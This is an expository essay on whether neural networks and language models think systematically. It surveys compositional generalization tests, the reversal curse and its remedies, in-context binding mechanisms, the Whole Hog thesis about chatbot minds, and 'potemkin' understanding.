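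Next, Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the word for "repeat three times" other meanings, from repeating the disc once to repeating it more than eight times. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs. The network couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which means leaving it as it is. For two to eight repetitions, its accuracy fell as the number rose, and rules with longer outputs had also been rarer in training. Outside that range, it failed even when the query was identical to one of the examples and it only had to copy the answer.

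They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. When every length from two to eight was equally common, the network barely generalized. When they left out rules that produced four discs, the network couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though it had been trained on three and five repetitions.

Lake and Baroni had said that their method doesn't automatically cover forms of generalization the network hasn't practised, so the failure at nine repetitions is unsurprising. The failures at four repetitions and on the original test language are more damaging. Lake and Baroni also reported that their best network could infer some rules that were absent from its training. These findings can both be right, since a rule can be new without requiring a new number of discs, but then the network's ability to learn new rules is uneven, which its average score doesn't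 show.

### Are people any better?

People gave wrong answers 19.3 per cent of the time in Lake and Baroni's experiment, so someone defending the network could argue that people aren't perfectly systematic either. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a person may have an ability and still make mistakes in using it. She might stumble over a sentence about Bill, for example, because of a bad experience with someone of that name. A network that reproduces her mistakes hasn't thereby acquired the underlying ability. They also doubt that people would fail in the ways the network did, and expect that anyone who had practised repeating things three and five times would manage four. They are almost certainly right, but nobody had tested people on these queries, and the experiment would be cheap to run.

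Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) offer a more radical defence in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, arguing that natural languages don't run on strict rules, so tests like SCAN and COGS are the wrong standard for language models. Lake and Baroni wrote in 2017 that anyone who learns a new verb, "dax", will at once understand "dax twice". But "twice" doesn't combine with every verb in the same way. To "think twice" is to hesitate, and "going twice" makes people think of an auction. Adjectives vary too, as "green tea" is more yellow than green. On their view, speakers know a huge number of partly fixed patterns, each with its own limits on what can fill the gaps, and fully general rules are at most a special case.

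This seems right about English, and it is a fair complaint about some of the COGS tests. One of them requires the network to go from "Jane shipped the cake to John" to "Jane shipped John the cake". Many English verbs allow this change, but "donate" doesn't, and Kim and Linzen acknowledge that they tested only whether networks extend such patterns, not whether they avoid extending them to verbs that don't allow them. But the defence doesn't help with "The cake on the plate burned", because no English speaker would hesitate over it. It doesn't help much with SCAN either, because "twice" has only one meaning there and the network had plenty of evidence for it.

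If Weissweiler and colleagues are right, even sentences combine less freely than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, which further weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from language to thought. But most of the answers in the 2023 experiment show that people can apply a rule to new words when a task requires it, and that ability still needs explaining.

### Variety and size

If the 2017 networks failed because nothing in their training separated "jump" from the way it was used, a more varied training set should help. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, tested this using a modified SCAN with eight verbs. Every command joins two shorter ones, as in "run left and jump twice". One verb, such as "jump", appeared only after "and" in training but always before it in the test, as in "jump twice and run left". This test is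 less demanding than Hadley's strong level because the training includes phrases like "jump twice", though only in the second half of the command.

They then varied how predictable the verb after "and" was in training. They measured this by entropy, the sum over all the verbs of *p* × log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the fraction of the time a verb appears there. If all eight verbs are equally common, the entropy is 8 × ⅛ × 3 = 3 bits. With four equally common verbs it is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits, and if the verb is always "jump" it is zero.

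The networks did much better as the entropy rose, from poor results at 1 bit to good generalization at 3 bits with no special design. An entropy of 2 bits can come from using only four verbs, equally often, or from keeping all eight but having "jump" fill about 63 per cent of the places while the other seven share the rest. At this entropy, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored about 80 per cent with four verbs and close to 100 per cent with eight. So a transformer seems to learn better from many different words that appear occasionally than from a few that appear regularly. The opposite seemed to hold for the two older designs that Wold and colleagues tested.

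This fits Evans's point that we have no reason to divide a thought into parts that never appear elsewhere. When "jump" is almost the only verb after "and", the training data hardly distinguishes the verb from its position, so a network could treat "and jump" as one unit and rarely go wrong. Every other verb that appears after "and" is evidence that the verb and the position are separate.

Wold and colleagues got similar results from 3,000 and 6,000 different examples of the same kind, and larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Kim and Linzen had also found that a transformer five times the size was no better at COGS. Wold and colleagues then tested a network from earlier work whose designers had made the verbs interchangeable from the start. It solved the task at every level of entropy. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted roughly this result, although the designers had to specify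 in advance which words were verbs.

None of these networks had more than about fifty million weights, so we can infer little from them about models thousands of times larger. Pretraining on ordinary text helps with some tests. According to figures Wu and colleagues collected, the language model T5 scored 97 per cent on the COGS tests with new words in known structures, but zero on sentences like "The cake on the plate burned". T5's pretraining text must have included many sentences of that form, which is another reason to suspect that the notation was part of the difficulty.

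Goodale and Mascarenhas report that GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023, but language models have improved so much since then that this figure is out of date. A high score from a current model on SCAN or COGS would also be hard to interpret, since both have been public for years and may be in its training data. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be restricted to networks that researchers train themselves, because otherwise they can't know which combinations are new. Testing a model on a newly invented language, with the examples in the prompt, avoids part of this problem, because the training data can't contain the words with those meanings, though it may well contain puzzles of the same kind.

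### From behaviour to representations

Vegner and colleagues argue that much of this research addresses the wrong question. Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about how minds represent things, but most of these tests measure only what a network does. A network could score well without representing things systematically, or score badly even though it does.

A high score is no evidence of reusable parts if a network can pass the test without them. Vegner and colleagues think many popular tests have this problem because they require only the weak or quasi level. If a network passed a test that required the strong level, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that its representations have parts. But that inference relies on their theory, and someone who rejects the theory will want to look inside the network. If researchers found no such parts there, they would have met the challenge that Fodor and Pylyshyn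 set in 1988.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. A network may lack the parts, or have them but be unable to use them in the task. In COGS, for example, a network might represent the burning cake correctly and then fail to write the number 1 in the right place.

The same doubt applies to the network that couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times. The obvious explanation is that it has no general representation of repeating, only separate routines for two, three, four and so on. But it also failed to copy nine discs from an example in its input, which requires no rule, so perhaps it had computed the right answer and couldn't produce an output that long. That explanation works less well for its failure to repeat a disc once. Length can't have been the obstacle there, because in training it had often answered a one-word query with a single disc. Nor can length explain its failure with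 the colour yellow, which it produced without difficulty in other answers.

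## Language models that learn a fact in one direction

In 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found more generally that language models that had learned "A is B" from their training text often couldn't say who or what B was.

This looks like the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds never have, except that "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" describe a single fact. "John loves Mary", by contrast, can be true without "Mary loves John" being true. For this reason, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the slogan about "A is B" can mislead. A fair test has to use the proper inverse of a relation, such as "child of"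 for "parent of", because a model that only swapped the names would infer "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary".

### Invented celebrities

Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly which sentences GPT-4 had been trained on, so Berglund and colleagues invented fictional people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They trained GPT-3, an earlier model, further on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each phrased 30 ways. They also included other facts in both orders, in case that helped the model learn that such sentences can be reversed. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version of GPT-3 on new questions.

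| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is lower partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word.

A model that scored zero could still have learned something, if the right name had become more likely but not the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the right name and a random name from the same set. They found no detectable difference in any of four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. Training on a larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did switching to Meta's Llama model.

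For the test on real people, they asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it answered correctly for only 33 per cent, even though they allowed ten attempts at each question. The second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the gap is wider than the difference between these two figures.

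OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of the failures. But Llama models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people who had learned something in one direction did no better than chance in the other.

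### When the fact is in the prompt

The most important result for what a model can think is in an appendix. Berglund and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3 without the further training each invented fact in the prompt, then immediately asked the reversed question. They tested four sizes of model in two orders. The models scored 100 per cent on seven of the eight tests, and the smallest model scored 96.67 per cent on the other.

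So the failure concerns facts stored in a model's weights, and it doesn't show that the model can't represent the reversed thought. A woman who has never heard of "A Journey Through Time" can't tell you who directed it, but she can understand the suggestion that Daphne Barrington did. Evans's constraint and Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity both concern which thoughts a thinker can have, and neither requires the thinker to know which of them are true. Vegner and colleagues note that one unsystematic stage of a system can hide systematic representations in another. Here the unsystematic stage would be the one that stores or retrieves facts.

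Not every model can reverse facts in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that small GPT-2-style models made reversal errors about fathers and sons, even when the previous sentence stated the fact. The test on GPT-3 was also easy, because a model could have passed by copying the answer from the sentence just before the question. Prompts about two or more people are a better test.

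### Why training works in one direction

During training, a language model predicts each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. When the model reaches "director" in the sentence about Daphne Barrington, training adjusts the weights to make that word more likely after her name. The model never has to predict her name from the title of her film, because the title comes later. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the adjustment adds the film to what the model stores about Barrington without adding her to what it stores about the film. Doing both would be sensible, but training rewards the model only for predicting the next word.

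If this is right, models with a different training objective should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored zero.

More text would help only if it stated the same facts in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most names and topics are rare even in trillions of words. Many facts about them will therefore appear only a few times, and perhaps always in the same direction.

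The training task explains one particular gap, the reversal curse, but this doesn't support the broader claim that language models only predict words. Millière and Buckner call that inference a fallacy, because it treats the task a system was trained on as a complete description of what the system does.

### A binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, think the order of prediction is only part of the explanation. They trained small transformers on made-up facts, each linking one individual to another. The training data included both directions of every fact for one set of individuals, so the network could learn that the relations were reversible. It included only one direction for a second set, and the test asked for the other.

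Ordinary networks did well when each individual had a single symbol of its own. Wang and Sun scored the networks by the rank of the correct answer, giving 1 for first place, a half for second, and so on, and the averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. But when every individual had a two-part name, like a person's, and shared each part with others, every design they tried had zero accuracy on reversed facts.

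They propose two causes. The first is inconsistency. A transformer's early layers recognise names it has read, and its late layers prepare names it is about to write, but nothing in the training connects the two. In effect, the network has one representation of Tom as a subject and another of Tom as an answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about features like "John-agent" and "John-patient".

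The second cause is entanglement. Suppose a network represents people with three units. "Tom Smith" activates the first and second, and "Tom Jones" activates the second and third. Training changes the outgoing connections of whichever units are active, so a lesson about Tom Jones also alters what the network has stored about Tom Smith. In Wang and Sun's formula, the size of this unwanted change depends on the overlap between the two patterns, 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, while the size of the intended change depends on the overlap of Tom Jones's pattern with itself, 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Every lesson about Tom Jones therefore shifts what the network has stored about Tom Smith half as far in the same direction.

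To separate the two causes, they changed one thing at a time. They first had the network predict its own internal representation of the answer instead of the words, so that it had to represent an individual similarly in both roles. This network learned to reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers or let more individuals share a name. A memory layer that kept similar names apart improved it a great deal. The same layer did not help an ordinary network, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic problem.

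Larger models seem to be consistent about some things. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model's output turned to the bridge in every conversation and even included claims to be the bridge. So the model used the same representation to process input about the bridge and to generate text about it. Perhaps a model forms such a representation only for things that appear often in its training data, in which case it would have none for Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

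### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is to supply the missing direction. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" would become "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne". The reversed sentence is false as English, but training on it teaches the model to predict the composer from the work. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reports that a different method of further training improved Llama's performance by about 70 percentage points. Researchers were still working on remedies for ordinary next-word models in 2026, as in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*.

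Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what changes inside a model when a remedy works. They compared two kinds of training in which a model restores hidden words. One used networks that can read a sentence in both directions. The other gave an ordinary next-word model a sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that answers the reversed question.

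| Facts | Reads both directions | Next-word model with gaps | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is strong evidence for the prediction explanation. The models learned to reverse a fact only if training had sometimes made them predict the name from the rest of the sentence.

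If a model stored each fact once, in a form that served both directions, its internal state for "A is B" should be closer to its state for "B is A" than to its states for unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the states for the two directions stayed far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse, but for the next-word model it couldn't distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the remedies add a second entry to the model's memory. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two entries may still be linked in a more complicated way.

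Wang and Sun consider their own network a better solution because it doesn't rely on extra data, but they admit that it needed a lot of help. They had to know in advance where in the network the concepts would be. The memory layer also required every name to belong to one individual and every individual to have one name, so it would do badly with someone who uses a nickname.

The newest next-word model in these experiments was Gemma-3 4B, a small model from 2025. With ordinary training, it still scored close to zero on reversed facts. We can infer little from this about the leading models of 2026, which are much larger and can reason at length before answering. Such a model could find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by going through actors one by one and recalling each one's mother, which uses every fact in the direction the model learned it. Its training data may also include discussions of the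 Tom Cruise example, which was published in 2023. A fair test would need newly invented facts and a way to stop the model from working through candidates before it answers.

### Two people in one prompt

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Llama models short prompts about where people live. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. To answer questions about both people, the model has to keep track of who goes with which country, because copying the nearest name or country isn't enough.

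They propose that the model does this with tags. Its activity at the word "Alice" is the sum of a pattern for Alice and a tag, which is another pattern meaning roughly "first pair". Its activity at "France" is the sum of a pattern for France and a matching tag. Bob and Thailand have tags for the second pair. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt had to change a tag without changing the country. They averaged the model's activity over many prompts, separately for the first and second country, and subtracted one average from the other. The particular countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the countries' tags. They swapped the names' tags in the same way. The table shows what the model should answer about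 Bob after each change, and how often it still gave the original answer, Bangkok.

| Swap | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Predicted answer | Original answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Bangkok | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Paris | 3% |
| Names' tags | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Paris | 1% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Bangkok | 99% |

After a swap, the model nearly always gave the other answer, and a second swap undid the first. If the swaps had merely damaged the model, it would have been right about half the time by chance. Adding random patterns of the same size had almost no effect.

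The tags don't seem to be tied to any particular subject. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. With tags from a task about coloured shapes, the model was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task and 33 per cent for guessing. With tags from a task that had longer descriptions of people, it was right only 47 per cent of the time. Tagging was more reliable in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

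Smolensky's tensor products multiply names by roles, because adding everything into a single state would lose the information about which name fills which role. The Llama model only adds, but it keeps a separate state for every word in the prompt, so Alice's tag can't get mixed up with Bob's. The experiment leaves open how the model would handle "John loves Mary and Mary loves Bill". Matching tags would show that John and Mary belong together, but the model would also need to record which one loves the other. The experiment didn't test this, because its sentences paired people with countries, and only the person can live in the country.

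### Twenty people in one prompt

The tags are less reliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with prompts listing up to 20 pairs and found that the models used three methods at once.

Their test compares two prompts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the second question into its run on the first prompt. Each method predicts a different answer:

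- If the copied state means "the second pair", the model will answer jam, because Joe and jam come second in the first prompt.
- If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model will answer ale.
- If it points directly to the word "pie", the model will answer pie.

For the first and last pairs in a list of 20, the models relied almost entirely on the order of the pairs. For pairs in the middle, order accounted for only about 20 per cent of their behaviour and often led them to a neighbouring pair, so they compensated with the other two methods. A formula combining all three methods scored 0.95 for how well it matched a model's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming the model chose at random.

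The third method exists because a next-word model can use only the current and earlier words at each position. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the state at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later. "What does Tim love?" and "Who loves tea?" therefore need different methods. The two directions are asymmetric even within a prompt, although the models have learned to work around this.

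The methods weakened with much longer prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the pairs. After about 10,000 tokens of filler, information about order had nearly disappeared for most of the first half of the list. The researchers think this may help explain why language models often overlook things in the middle of a long text.

### Learning to follow a variable

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how a small transformer learned to track the value of each variable in a program. They trained it on 450,000 short programs with 16 assignments each. In a shortened example, the program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the network has to give the value of w. To do this, it must trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2, ignoring lines that lead elsewhere. The longest chains had four steps.

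The network learned in stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the network began to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later in training, accuracy rose to over 99.9 per cent on new programs, wherever the answer was.

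By then the network was passing the value along the chain from line to line. Wu and colleagues also found separate parts of its activity for numbers and for variable names. Replacing only the number part with its counterpart from another program changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and replacing only the name part did so 87 per cent. They compare this to a computer's memory, in which a program can look up a value by its address.

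The network kept its first shortcut, usually still sending the number straight to the end when the answer was on the first line, and used the general method only when the shortcut would have failed. The account of the general method is incomplete, because the researchers could trace the value only partway through the longest chains and didn't test chains of more than four steps. Different steps mostly happen in successive layers, so a network with 12 layers probably couldn't follow a very long chain.

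### A rule that works by position

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) studies a still smaller network and comes closer to explaining how a transformer applies a rule to new words. The task is much like the one with "dax" and "fep". Suppose a prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and gives the meaning of "A S D" as pink red. The network has to infer that S swaps its two neighbours and then output the meaning of "B S A".

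1. The network marks each colour with the position of its letter in the question. Blue gets "first" because B comes first, and red gets "third".
2. It marks the colours in the worked example in the same way. In "A S D", pink gets "third" and red gets "first".
3. To produce the first colour of its answer, it looks at the first colour in the example's output. This is pink, which has the mark "third".
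4. It finds the colour that has the mark "third" in the question, which is red, and writes "red".
5. It repeats the procedure for the next colour. The example continues with red, marked "first", so the network writes "blue".

The network got 98 per cent of 2,000 new problems right. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position marks of A and B, the part of the network that selects the next colour switched from red to blue, as this account predicts. They couldn't fully change the network's final answers, because several other parts do similar work.

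The procedure isn't specific to any colour, so it should work equally well for all of them. The network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested did much better with green than with yellow, so it can't have been relying only on a procedure like this one. No rule in Tang and colleagues' task produced more than five colours, so it is also unclear how far the procedure would extend.

### Symbols, or something else

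A classicist could reasonably count these mechanisms as classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn required representations with parts and processes that respond to how the parts are arranged. A country and its tag are separable parts of one state, and swapping the tags changes the answer just as swapping the names in the sentence would. By that definition, a Llama model has a classical system for short lists of pairs. Fodor and McLaughlin might object that a sum of two patterns doesn't literally contain either of them. But researchers can change one pattern without changing the other, so the model behaves as though the sum contains both.

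It is harder to say that this system explains why the models are systematic. Nothing in a transformer's design makes it develop tags or follow chains of variables. The network Wu and colleagues trained had the same design when it was answering from the first line, and it would have kept doing so if they had stopped training then. The explanation has to include the training data, on which the shortcut failed often enough for the network to learn a general method. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the principles on which the system works to be enough to explain its systematicity.

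With longer lists, the models' recall also looks less like a computer's memory, which returns what is stored at an address as reliably from the middle as from the ends. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula, each of the three methods adds support to one or more possible answers, and the total determines how likely each answer is. This is much like the system of soft constraints that Smolensky expected. A classicist could treat the errors as limits of memory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did for sentences that people can't follow, since people also remember the beginning and end of a list best. But this defence explains only why the models make mistakes, not why they use different methods to answer "What does Tim love?" and "Who loves tea?"

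Matching tags doesn't depend on an accident of the training data, as a shortcut like "answer with the number on the first line" does, so it would be too harsh to call all of this a collection of shortcuts. But the prompt helps the models a lot by listing the names one at a time, in an order that already shows who goes with whom, and the transformer keeps a separate state for each word.

Stored facts come without that help, and the evidence suggests that models keep them in something closer to a lookup table. If a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries, changing one should leave the other unchanged. Berglund and colleagues cite a study in which researchers edited facts directly in a model's weights, and the edits took effect in only one direction.

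## A chatbot that answers correctly and misapplies the concept

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name. A correct answer from a language model may therefore be weaker evidence of what else it knows than the same answer from a person would be. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, nevertheless think we can learn a great deal from a chatbot's answers. They argue that ChatGPT has a mind on a par with ours, and that it knows, believes and wants things, makes plans and acts on them. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

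### From one answer to a whole mind

Their argument starts from an observation anyone can make, that ChatGPT understands you when you ask for the capital of France and tells you it is Paris. From there, the argument takes seven steps to the conclusion that ChatGPT has the rest of a mind.

| If a system | then it |
|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine |
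| can be relied on to get different questions about a subject right | has some knowledge of that subject |
| knows things | believes them |
| answers questions | performs actions, since speech acts are actions |
| performs actions | has intentions that guide them |
| has intentions | has the goal of carrying them out |
| can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit questions | can reason about what to do and what is true |

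The first link is the claim that ChatGPT has word meanings and a way of combining them, and most of the others are claims that it has attitudes. Cappelen and Dever defend the links together because they think each one makes the others more plausible. For example, it is easier to argue that something has beliefs if it also acts, since beliefs guide actions.

They don't claim that these links are necessary truths. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Likewise, they say, actions are strong evidence of intentions even if an action without an intention is possible. An atomist of Fodor's kind, who thinks there could be a creature with a single mental state, can accept the links if he thinks we are unlikely ever to meet one. John Searle's Chinese room doesn't refute the links either. Searle imagined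 a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word of it. At most, this shows that our evidence could mislead us, which we already knew.

However, if we treat the links as evidence rather than necessary truths, they may not hold for chatbots, because we generalized them from people. If they often fail in language models, their reliability in people doesn't make them good evidence about a chatbot.

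A similar doubt applies to Cappelen and Dever's starting claim that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, with a success rate well over 99 per cent. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly. But nearly all of these successes are easy cases. An ability that always separates people from refrigerators could be useless for judging something that talks like a person and is built like neither. Perhaps we detect *people*, who happen to have minds. Cappelen and Dever answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. We do, but a story's author has usually decided that those creatures have minds, so fiction doesn't test whether our attributions are right. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgments about chatbots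 reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, though as its title indicates, it doesn't conclude that chatbots' words are meaningless.

### An atomist about Claude

Cappelen and Dever also discuss an atomist called Adam, who rejects the links themselves. Adam asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude says Madrid. Adam agrees that Claude understood and answered his question, but denies that Claude *knows* what the capital of Spain is.

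They reply that if correct answers aren't evidence of knowledge, it is hard to see how we could find out what anyone knows. Exams would be pointless, and if a friend correctly told us who directed a French film, that would give us no reason to ask for their advice again. If Adam doubts only Claude, he needs a reason for treating it differently. His view also makes Claude's success an unexplained fluke and gives him no reason to expect more correct answers.

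The reply works well against someone who doubts in general that correct answers are evidence of knowledge, but Adam can resist it if he doubts only Claude. We trust exams because we know a lot about how pupils learn and go wrong, and we know much less about how Claude does. Adam also doesn't have to call Claude's success a fluke, since an almanac gives the right capital every time and nobody thinks it knows anything. He can say that "Madrid" often follows "the capital of Spain is" in the text Claude learned from, which would explain why Claude gets common questions right and lead us to expect mistakes about obscure places.

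However, an almanac doesn't understand questions, and Adam has already granted that Claude does. If Claude understands a question about Spain in almost any wording and reliably picks the right city, it does most of what we normally mean by knowing the answer. It is therefore hard for Adam to maintain that Claude understands the question but doesn't know the answer. He would be better off denying that Claude understood him, which would make him what Cappelen and Dever call a reductionist.

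Adam has a better case about what else we can expect Claude to know. Cappelen and Dever say that if we discover that Claude knows the capital of Spain, we can conclude that it knows a lot about geography in general. This is a fair guess about a person, but the reversal curse shows how badly such a guess can fail for a model, even about a single fact. So Adam could concede that Claude knows about Madrid and still deny that we can infer much else about what it knows.

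Cappelen and Dever say their thesis has "massive moral, social and political implications", which they leave for later work. They also suggest that one could extend the argument to emotions and to whether things can go better or worse for a chatbot. But they deliberately say nothing about consciousness, so anyone who thinks only conscious beings can be harmed will need a further argument to conclude that chatbots can be.

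### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained this correctly. When asked to write in the scheme, however, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then recognised that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

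Exams work for people even though an exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough. A haiku, for instance, has three lines with five, seven and five syllables. The table shows a hypothetical case in which people make only two mistakes about this pattern.

| | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 4-4-4 poem a haiku? |
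|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Someone who thinks any three lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model | Yes | No | Yes |

Among the people, only the one who understands haikus says the 5-8-5 poem is not a haiku, so an examiner testing people could ask that question alone. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that identifies the people who understand a concept a "keystone". The model also answers the question correctly, but it misunderstands haikus in a way that no person does, so it is wrong about the 4-4-4 poem. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant piece of text 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. A system has potemkin understanding if its function matches the correct one on the whole keystone but differs from it on some other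 text.

To find out how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts (12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how well the models applied the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported rate | Answers that were wrong | Range across models |
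|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5–33% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a part missing | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

A model that guessed would get half of the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1. The reported rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong.

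Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers are consistent. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then classified them in a separate query. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted their earlier answers in more than 30 per cent of cases, but none of the other seven did so in more than 10 per cent. They conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o better than Qwen2-VL, which had the worst or joint worst score on all three tasks. Qwen2-VL contradicted its earlier answers only 6.5 per cent of the time, so its failures look more like ordinary misunderstandings.

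### A question about cousins

Another of their tests needs no human graders. When a model answers an exam question correctly, it has to write new questions about the same concept, answer them, and then grade its own answers. Any mismatch counts as a potemkin.

In one case, Claude correctly said that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude answered that the two people were third cousins, but disagreed with this answer when it had to grade it.

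Claude's first answer was right. The two brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, who include both speakers, are third cousins. The mistake was in the grading. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases because a grader who understood the concept would have graded correctly. That seems too strict, since a teacher who knew what a third cousin was could make the same slip while counting generations.

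In this test the models graded answers incorrectly about 31 per cent of the time, and the reported rate of 0.62 is double that figure. The models also had to insert a subtle error into some of their own answers and then detect it. A model could fail this part because it hadn't introduced a real error, or because it had hidden one too well. Mancoridis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because a model may also approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing. But it is a lower bound on mistakes of any kind, including some that have little to do with the concept.

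### What the failures measure

The study reports no scores for people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and give examples. But they chose those examples to make this point, and some of the tasks look hard. One is to construct a game with three options for each player, an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and no repeated numbers. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to construct a game, but it misclassified only 18 per cent of the game-theory examples. It may have understood the ideas reasonably well but had trouble meeting all the conditions at once.

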